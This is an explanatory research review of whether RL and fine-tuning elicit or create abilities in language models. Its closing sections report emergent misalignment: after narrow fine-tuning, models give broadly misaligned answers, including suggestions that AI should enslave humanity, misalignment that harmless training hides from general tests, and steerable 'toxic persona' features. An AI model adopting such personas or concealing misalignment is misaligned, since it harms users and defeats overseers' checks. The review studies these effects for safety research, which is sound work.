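Qu tested this division with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns 23451 into 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu first gave three small models different kinds of SFT and then trained them all with the same RL procedure. The table shows their accuracy on new problems before and after RL.

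| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

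Models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation perfectly, but before RL they never combined the two correctly in the test. Two of the three models learned nothing from RL. A hundred examples of the combined operation were enough to produce some successes, and RL then greatly improved performance.

Gemma went from no successes in the test to 48%, but it may not be an exception. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, a test of 9,600 attempts would show no successes nearly two times in three. RL can therefore amplify a success too rare to show up reliably in a fairly large test.

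Several other studies found that RL needed a start of this kind. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL improved performance on chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if the SFT data had included chains of two. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports accuracy below 3% on chains of four string functions when models were trained with RL alone. SFT on combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to 50% with half as much training data as the RL-only runs.

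The model used by Yuan and colleagues may have sometimes nested two functions correctly before RL, which would resolve this tension. Their finding that the starting model partly caught up at this depth supports this.

The choice of training tasks also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on separate mathematical skills. The models often mastered these skills but rarely combined them successfully. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on individual skills is often not enough for tasks that combine them, while RL on the combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

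*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) directly compares amplification and composition by applying the same RL training to two models. The first had learned only the individual skills through SFT, and its RL-trained version stayed ahead of it as the number of attempts rose to 512. The second had learned the combined task through SFT, and it matched its RL-trained version by 32 attempts.

Qu's second measure, which tests skills individually, is less useful so far. Models that had learned F and were then trained on 300 combined examples used G correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform G by itself, which shows that a model can have a skill and fail a direct test of it. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing skills separately improves predictions of what RL can do.

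### Elicitation at every step, creation overall

Li and Liu approach the same division through theory, by treating both SFT and RL as ways to minimise a free energy:

average energy + β × (distance from the base model).

The energy is low for responses that the training favours. In RL, the energy is the negative of the reward, which leads to the reweighting formula given earlier. In SFT, it depends on how much more common a response is in the examples than in the base model's output. If the base model never gives a response that appears in the examples, the energy has no finite value and reweighting can no longer describe the training.

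They distinguish four cases:

1. The base model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more stable.
2. The behaviour is rare but appears with enough sampling, so a reward can amplify it.
3. The behaviour lies behind a barrier, because the model has to pass through several unlikely intermediate steps to reach it.
4. The base model cannot produce the behaviour, and training has to bring in new information.

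The first two are elicitation. In the third, Li and Liu argue, a reward for the final answer is not enough, and training also needs something that helps the model reach that answer, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps or tool use. They accept that RL can help create abilities but credit the whole system rather than the reward alone.

However, the reweighting formula explains little about where RL fails. Abdulsalam and colleagues used a reward of 1 and set β to 0.001. With these values, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e^1000, enough to make almost any possible solution dominant. Their training applies the penalty token by token, so the formula matches it only loosely. In practice, RL is limited by whether the model ever samples a success during training, as Qu's experiments show.

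The formula also leaves out the order of learning. In the earlier example, the model solves an eight-function problem once in 15,000 attempts. If it first trains with RL on two-function problems, where 9% of attempts succeed, the reliability of each step can rise to 95%. The model can then solve eight-function problems in a few attempts. Each update reinforces only what the current model has produced, which is elicitation, but the final model can do things the original could not do in any practical number of attempts, which is creation by Li and Liu's definition. Training on easier problems first can therefore take a model across a barrier without search or tools.

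Li and Liu also recommend comparing RL with SFT on successful samples, because ordinary SFT may lack the rare successes that RL can find. Rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT of this kind, did worse than RL both on nested functions and in the grammar, so finding and imitating successes cannot be RL's only advantage in those experiments.

### Sampling does not identify a circuit

All these results describe behaviour, so neither side has shown which circuits RL uses. A high pass@k does not show that the base model has the circuit that RL will strengthen. The base model might solve a problem once in 200 attempts by any of several unreliable methods, while RL builds a new, reliable one. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained could reach the same answer through code or ordinary language, and the two methods may use quite different circuits.

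A pass@k of zero does not show that a circuit is missing either, as the earlier example of twenty gated steps illustrates.

The crosscoder comparisons of base and RL-trained models address the question more directly, and they show few features specific to one model. But RL could connect existing features in new ways without adding any, and a merged contraction might be this kind of change.

The grammar model would be a good place to test this because it is small and its rules are known. A researcher could find the components that contract "ae" and "bc" in the pretrained model, then disable them in the RL-trained model as it goes directly from "bae" to "a". If the merged step still works, the model has probably learned a separate rule. If it fails, the researcher could replace the internal signal for the intermediate "c" with the signal for another letter. If the answer changes to match, that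 would show that the RL-trained model computes the two contractions in sequence, using parts it already had. Copying the "c" signal into the pretrained model at the same point would then show whether those parts were already connected before RL.

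## Does learning from very little show that the ability was already there?

Researchers can measure how little training it takes to bring out an ability, instead of counting what a base model can already solve. If a tiny change to the weights, a handful of examples or a reward unrelated to correctness greatly improves a model, the model can have learned only a limited amount from the training, so the rest of the improvement seems to have come from what was already in the model. The same argument could be made about the 200 assistant examples that brought out caving in Llama. But a small amount of information can do several things besides switching on a complete dormant circuit.

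### What fits in 26 bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few numbers RL needs to adjust. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the directions along which each weight matrix W acts most strongly (UΣVᵀ, its truncated singular value decomposition) and changes the matrix only along those:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

The matrices P are random and fixed, so training sets only the numbers v. In the smallest versions, every matrix in the model shares the same few numbers. Thirteen numbers can therefore shift billions of weights, but only in a limited range of ways. At 16 bits each, they hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes, which is about a twentieth the size of the program that was enough for grade-school mathematics in Olmo3-32B.

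The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO on hard mathematics problems. The first and last rows come from another team's experiments.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

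Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average gain from training every weight. The paper's best-known result, 91% on GSM8K with 13 parameters, is harder to interpret because the paper lists the model's score before this training as 76% in one place and 88% in another. The gain is therefore either 15 points or about 3.

An update of 208 bits is too small to hold a body of new mathematics. At 10 bits each, it could store only about 20 whole-number answers. But 208 bits is 26 bytes, which is enough to spell out a short instruction such as "Check each step carefully." Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

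Even within this limit, a very small update could in principle specify a connection between components that the base model lacked. If a model has 1,000 components that produce something useful and 1,000 that could use it, specifying one pair to connect takes only about 20 bits. A low bit count is therefore better evidence that the parts were already present than that the whole circuit was.

A failure to learn from a small update also doesn't show that an ability is absent. With the same 13 parameters, SFT reached only 83% on GSM8K, although RL had found values for them that give 91%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to absorb under each method. SFT trains the model to reproduce every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. The amount of training a model needs therefore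 depends on the method as well as on what the model contains.

The number of trained parameters needed also depends on the model. Llama needed about ten times as many as Qwen to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. This may be because Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining, though the two families differ in other ways too.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly selected parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. *Bits That Count* measures the generalisable information a model learns in training, which it calls excess description length. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. This difference is useful, but needing little information doesn't by itself show that training switched on an existing ability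 if some new connections also take little information to specify.

A few examples can hold much more information than a few parameters. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. If each trace had 5,000 tokens, and each token gave the model half a bit of information on average, the traces would hold about 70,000 bits, or 350 times as much as TinyLoRA's 13 parameters. The same traces produced small or negative gains in the 1.5B and 7B versions, so the traces alone were not enough. The largest model may have already had the reasoning steps, or it may learn more from each example.

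Even when a tiny change is enough, ordinary fine-tuning may not rely on it. Gröger and colleagues split LoRA's effect into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies with the input. On their 17 tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the gain. But removing it still left 61%, so each part could produce most of the gain without the other.

### Sparse updates are still large

RL often leaves most weights unchanged even when all of them are trainable. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL or preference training such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT.

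A sparse update can still carry a lot of information. DPO changed about 19% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model. As with the subnetworks of random networks, the choice of which weights to change can itself carry information, here more than five billion bits. The updates also had nearly full rank in almost every matrix, so they were not confined to a few directions as LoRA's are. Sparsity therefore does not limit what RL could have added in the way that TinyLoRA's 208 bits do.

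Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed before. This produced almost the same model. With DPO, 94% of the weights matched those of the original trained model, and average test performance was slightly higher (41.9% against 40.3%). So the other weights did not need to change, although they could still be essential to the behaviour. Finding the subnetwork had also required a full training run.

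Different runs also tend to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretrained model has a partly transferable structure.

Rounding could partly explain both the sparsity and the overlap. The models store weights in bfloat16, where neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A saved weight of that size looks unchanged unless training moves it by at least about half that gap. The gaps are smaller closer to zero, so a change too small to show up in a large weight can show up in a small one. Two runs could therefore appear to change the same weights partly because those weights were small to begin with.

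Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse weight updates mainly to training data that closely resembles the model's own output. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Sparsity is therefore a sign that training stayed close to what the model already writes. That fits the idea that fine-tuning switches on an existing ability, but RL also stayed close to the model's own output in the grammar experiments, where it gradually built merged steps.

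### Random changes that help

If revealing an ability takes only a small change to a model, even a random change might do it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of pretrained models and measured how often this improved performance on a task. The share of helpful changes grew with model size. Most changes that helped with one task hurt others, so Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of task specialists.

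RandOpt, a training method based on this finding, generates up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and has them vote on each answer. It often matched or beat standard RL methods, though most of the RL-trained models it was compared with answered each question only once. The random changes contain no information about the task, and choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 can add at most about 400 bits of it.

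Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves. When a network had been trained on several types of curve, such as straight lines and waves, random changes to it produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. Small changes to an untrained network had almost no effect on its predictions. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them so well that the changes brought no improvement. Random changes therefore seem to bring out functions that the network already learned in pretraining.

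In language models, much of the gain comes simply from putting answers in the right format. Gan and Isola broke down the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but presented in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) showed that the weights need not change. They gave each copy a random preference for some tokens over others by adding a fixed random number to each token's logit. Selection and voting worked as before. They also tried ordinary repeated sampling with voting but no selection. The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 50 votes per question for every method except the first.

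| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the original model | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Random changes to weights (best 50 of 5,000) | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Random token preferences (best 50 of 1,000) | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Repeated sampling, no selection | 92.1% | 77.7% |

Voting can help this much because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. If a model is right in 40% of its attempts and its mistakes are spread over many answers, the right answer will nearly always be the most common one among 50 attempts. The model already had the ability and used it in 40% of attempts, so the ability was unreliable rather than dormant. Selection mattered more in weaker models, whose samples were right too rarely for voting alone to work.

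Dufour and colleagues do not rule out specialists near the pretrained weights, and Gröger and colleagues found some evidence for them in a test without voting. For each of their nine behaviours, Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could scale or rotate a trained steering vector before it lost half its effect. They then ran the same kind of random search and checked on new examples whether individual changed copies improved. The search never succeeded for the quarter of cases with the narrowest range, but it did for 17% of those with the widest. So a random change can sometimes switch on a behaviour, mainly when many different steering vectors would work. This was still uncommon, and in ten of the 18 models the search found no improvement on any of the nine behaviours.

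### When the reward is wrong or random

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that RL improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math models even when it rewarded answers at random or rewarded wrong ones. Such rewards cannot teach a model mathematics, so the improvement seemed to show that the ability was already present.

For some questions, the model already had the answer. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only part of a question from MATH-500. It could often fill in the rest and answer correctly, which suggests that the test had been in its training data. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B showed no such memorization. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen also got better at predicting the correct answers on MATH-500 but worse at predicting the text as a whole, while Llama got worse at both.

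To locate the mechanism, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the RL-trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer. Copying MLP outputs restored more of the improved accuracy than copying attention head outputs. The effect stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed almost no recovery at any layer. Because the effect was also high in earlier layers, this experiment alone does not single out layers 18 to 20, but the processing of memorised and other questions also diverged most in those layers.

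They then mixed the weights of the two models. The table shows accuracy on questions from MinervaMath, another contaminated test. They had classified these questions as memorised because the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards.

| Layers with RL-trained weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50% |
| All | 88% |
| All, except the MLPs in layers 18–20 | 72% |
| All, except the MLPs in layers 21–22 | 78% |
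| Only layers 18–20 | 42% |
| Only layers 21–22 | 32% |
| Only layers 18–22 | 46% |

Layers 18 to 20 account for a substantial part of the gain, but the trained weights in layers 18 to 22 give no gain alone, so the rest of the update matters too. The classification is also imprecise, since the original model should have scored close to zero on these questions but already scored 78% on the corresponding MATH-500 questions. On those MATH-500 questions, restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that RL had added.

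Yan and colleagues also turned selected neurons in layer 18 up or down, which raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8. They had chosen the neurons partly for promoting the right answer, so some effect was likely even without memorisation. But the same procedure had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, a test that Qwen had probably not seen.

In a more selective experiment, they suppressed the neurons only when a probe detected signs of memorisation. Of the 128 MATH-500 questions that RL had apparently fixed, the probe responded to 79, and suppression made the model fail 19. Retrieved answers therefore explain part of the improvement on this test, though suppression at a single layer may miss some of them. For that part, RL does seem to have activated a dormant memory of the test rather than a dormant way of reasoning, which nobody could have determined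 from the higher score alone.

### Random rewards on new problems

Memorised answers cannot explain gains on newly generated problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used such problems to turn random rewards into a test of what a model can do. A coin toss decides each reward, independently of the question, the response and everything that happened earlier in training. If R is the reward, C is whether the response is correct, X is the question and H is the training history, then

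I(R; C | X, H) = 0,

which means that the reward carries no information about correctness. This avoids the usual problem with probes, which can learn a task from the labels they receive.

With GRPO, a random reward is as likely to strengthen a response as to weaken it. These effects roughly cancel out on average, but any one run still drifts in some direction. Gan and Isola suggest that random rewards, like random noise, may work because many small changes to the model's weights happen to help.

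Mao and colleagues applied 500 steps of RL to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and tested the resulting models on arithmetic word problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to 82% on average, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. The next stage of training, called mid-training, uses more data chosen for particular tasks. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% to 40% on average.

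The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the others gained much less or nothing. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. Random rewards can reveal an ability, but a run with no improvement is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

The later model gained more partly because it responded more strongly to the same training, not only because it wrote better responses. Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint (the earlier model) and the first mid-training checkpoint (the later model) on identical sets of responses with identical random rewards. With responses written by the earlier model, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With responses written by the later model, the gains were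 2.9 and 13.7.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, training on random tokens never raised accuracy above 23%. The model trained with the instruction improved without seeing any problems during training, so it can hardly have learned a new method of calculation. It more likely became better at responding to the instruction, perhaps in a style it had picked up in mid-training. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

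The result at the end of pretraining is harder to classify. Correct rewards produced a gain of almost 80 points, which random rewards did not. RL may have built a missing part of the procedure, or the procedure may already have been complete but inactive, and random drift was unlikely to activate it. Training SFT models with the numbers hidden gave a similar pattern, with the strongest response again at later checkpoints, but this does not show which explanation is correct either.

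### Facts the model half knows

How fast a model learns something can also indicate what it knew before. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifiers of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary in which "ataxia" has the code HP:0001251. They trained the model with LoRA for 20 epochs and tested it on every term after each epoch.

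Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right. Picking codes at random from the 18,961 in the vocabulary would succeed for only about two of the 800 terms. The published averages imply that the model had latent knowledge of roughly 60.

| | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a term | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
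| Terms learned after 20 epochs | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Fastest learning | 21.1% of terms per epoch | 9.7% of terms per epoch |

Popularity could explain part of the difference, since common terms may be easier to learn for reasons other than latent knowledge. After adjusting for three measures of popularity, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found a hazard ratio of about 2.7, meaning that at any given point the model was on average 2.7 times as likely to learn a term if it had latent knowledge of it. The model also learned terms faster when it had more latent knowledge of them. Terms it had got right in at least 10% of samples took one epoch on average, compared with 3.4 for the other terms with latent knowledge.

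However, learning speed is a poor test of whether the model already knew any single fact. The model learned most of the terms it had shown no knowledge of, but more slowly. Some of these may have been partly known. If the model gives the right code 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in 50 samples.

Facts that never appeared in the training data are more informative. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a second vocabulary, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on other terms. The model had got 379 of these unseen terms wrong before training, and it got 22 of them right afterwards. Nearly all 22 were among the 40 or so terms with latent knowledge. The hazard ratio was 13.7, although with so few cases the plausible range runs from 4 to 43. Training had not supplied the codes for these 22 terms, so the model must already have had some information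 about them.

But a term counted as correct if the model got it right after any of the 20 epochs, even if it later got it wrong again. During those epochs, the model gave a wrong answer at least once for 24 of the 43 codes it had known at the start. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model switch between answers it found almost equally likely, sometimes to the right one and sometimes to a wrong one, without improving recall overall. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did not examine the model's internals, so it is unclear whether the faster learning came from strengthening an existing circuit or just from starting with a higher probability of the right answer.

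## Does narrow fine-tuning bring out a persona that was already there?

Cue-following shows that training can bring out a behaviour missing from the training data. A more alarming example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and analyse it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. In some of those answers, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

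In control experiments described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The insecure code in the second case was nearly the same as the code that produced the effect, so the code alone can't explain it.

### Two explanations for the breadth

One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of author. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calls this the inference account. Suppose a model's answers are a mixture of what a careful author and a reckless author would write:

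p(answer) = (1 − w) × p(answer | careful) + w × p(answer | reckless).

If w, the weight on the reckless author, starts at about 1 in 1,000, that author has almost no effect. If the reckless author is twice as likely as the other author to write each insecure program, ten such programs multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which makes the two authors equally likely. Since w is the same for every topic, the model now gives reckless medical advice too. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, both authors would write it, so the odds barely change. Gradient descent also gives more weight to whichever part of a mixture predicts the data better, though fine-tuning does not literally do this calculation. In this account, the reckless persona is the dormant circuit, and fine-tuning activates it by raising w.

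The rival explanation, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, is that the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning are a by-product of optimisation. Training changes weights that help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour, so no shared persona needs to exist beforehand. A related possibility is that narrow training undoes some of the model's earlier safety training, which had suppressed harmful answers.

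### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the persona inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect extended beyond code. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also caused broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. The misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

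Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text. They then used 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers to compare feature activations in GPT-4o before and after narrow fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most and kept the ten with the strongest effects in steering experiments.

The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active in pretraining text on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

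This method is biased toward old features, because an autoencoder trained before the narrow fine-tuning doesn't include features that the fine-tuning creates. The steering result, which avoids this bias, shows that steering GPT-4o along the toxic direction produced bad answers even before the narrow fine-tuning. This supports the claims that the persona was already present and that it was under-used.

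The feature also became more active before the behaviour appeared. When 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation had risen but the misalignment score was still zero. Measurable misalignment required 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This pattern could occur if a gate had opened slightly but competing signals still determined the answer.

Retraining on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on another subject seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

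Quick recovery may also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the recovery in its experiments was largely a side effect of differences in response length between the datasets. After correcting for length, the researchers could make the models misaligned again. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original training data.

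### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf tested the inference account more directly by identifying the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any narrow fine-tuning and then blocking it during training. To find the persona, Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

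Nadaf repeated this for many responses in four domains, including code and medicine. For each domain, he kept the four main directions of difference, which form a subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces overlap by about 0.0008. A similar procedure for writing style gave even more overlap between domains, but the shared persona subspace lay mostly outside the shared style subspace.

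To remove the persona, Nadaf subtracted the part of the activations h that lies in the subspace,

h′ = h − VVᵀh,

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one that span it. The table compares this with the other interventions. A separate model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
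|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning only | 27.7% | – |
| Persona removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Persona removed after fine-tuning | About 36% fewer | Almost unchanged |
| Persona added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0% |

Adding the subspace to the original model at increasing strengths raised misalignment from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. But Nadaf found these directions by telling the model that the speaker was reckless, so it is not surprising that they make it answer recklessly. The injection shows that the model can play this character, which a system prompt can also show, but not that fine-tuning works through the same directions.

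The removal experiment is more informative about that. Blocking one small subspace stopped broad misalignment, which should not have happened if training could easily reach it by other means. But the random control is weak because it matches the number of directions removed, not how much the model normally uses them. Removing any heavily used subspace might disrupt training more than removing a random one.

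Removing the persona after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. By then, the model may have had other ways to express the misalignment, or the intervention may work less well after training.

In another test, Nadaf prevented the weights that write to the residual stream from changing along the persona directions. Misalignment still reached 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This shows that fine-tuning does not have to write the persona directly into the weights. It also fits the idea that fine-tuning switches on an old mechanism, since existing weights could write more strongly along these directions if their inputs changed.

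### What the removal may also have removed

The main weakness is that removing the persona also abolished the narrow behaviour. A score for how well the model had learned the bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Giving reckless advice on one subject may itself depend on the reckless persona, as the inference account would predict. But the intervention might also have stopped the model from learning to play any bad character, or from learning the task at all. If the model learned nothing harmful, it had no harmful behaviour to extend to other subjects. The score cannot distinguish between these explanations because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

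Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated the narrow behaviour from the broader misalignment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Using answers from narrowly fine-tuned models, they identified a sparse set of weights that support misaligned answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They set these weights to zero before fine-tuning. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less misalignment outside it. Weights chosen using one subject, such as extreme sports, often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another, such as medicine, when they were pruned. Pruning random weights did not have this effect.

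This is better evidence that the broad effect depends on something in the original model that the narrow task does not require. It does not show that those weights encode a persona, because training might also need them to build a new mechanism.

Nadaf's other tests of the two accounts were less conclusive. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing, but a first step on harmless chat pushed it further than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on educational code gave 4.5% to 8.0%. This model therefore didn't show the contrast that motivates the inference account, in which insecure code causes more misalignment than educational code.

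Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one should strengthen the evidence that its author is reckless. In Nadaf's experiment, this did make misaligned answers more likely than the controls predicted. But the result reversed when Nadaf measured the likelihood of misaligned answers relative to that of aligned ones, and the judged rates of misalignment did not differ reliably.

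### Did pretraining supply it?

Nadaf's experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so they cannot show whether the persona came from pretraining. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant character. Removing only the part that does not overlap still reduced misalignment to zero, so the result does not depend on the shared part. But post-training could also have shaped the rest.

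In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions much earlier in training. They took 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and had each continue stories about an evil or a harmless character. The difference in activations gave them a steering vector for evil. They could extract one after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from these early checkpoints made even the final post-trained model behave evilly. But the direction changed considerably during pretraining, as the early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end.

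A direction for evil characters can therefore come from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test whether narrow fine-tuning uses it, and they studied a different model than Nadaf did. The missing experiment is to extract the subspace from a base model and remove it while fine-tuning the post-trained version.

A model does not seem to need any particular kind of text about AI in its pretraining data to become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the discussion of AI in the pretraining data of four models, and all four became misaligned when narrowly fine-tuned. They included one trained on filtered data and another trained on extra examples of aligned behaviour. If these models relied on a pretrained persona, they could have learned it from fictional villains or other human characters.

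### Tracing the features to web documents

Data attribution is the search for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies it to the fine-tuning data and finds that the examples that cause the most misalignment differ from model to model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the kind of pretraining text that might have produced the persona features.

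They began by repeating OpenAI's analysis in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each subject of advice, they compared a model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice, so changes due to the subject itself should cancel out. They selected 126 features that seemed related to misalignment, and 25 of these induced it when used to steer the models trained on good advice. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random almost never induced misalignment.

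However, the features that best induced misalignment were not always the best at removing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably restore aligned behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. In Llama fine-tuned on bad medical data, strengthening a feature for the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 23% to 2%. Fine-tuning may therefore cause misalignment partly by weakening the assistant persona, as well as by strengthening a bad one.

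Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic commentary. The models' pretraining data is not public, so these documents only indicate what kind of text may have shaped the features. A document can also activate a feature without helping to create it.

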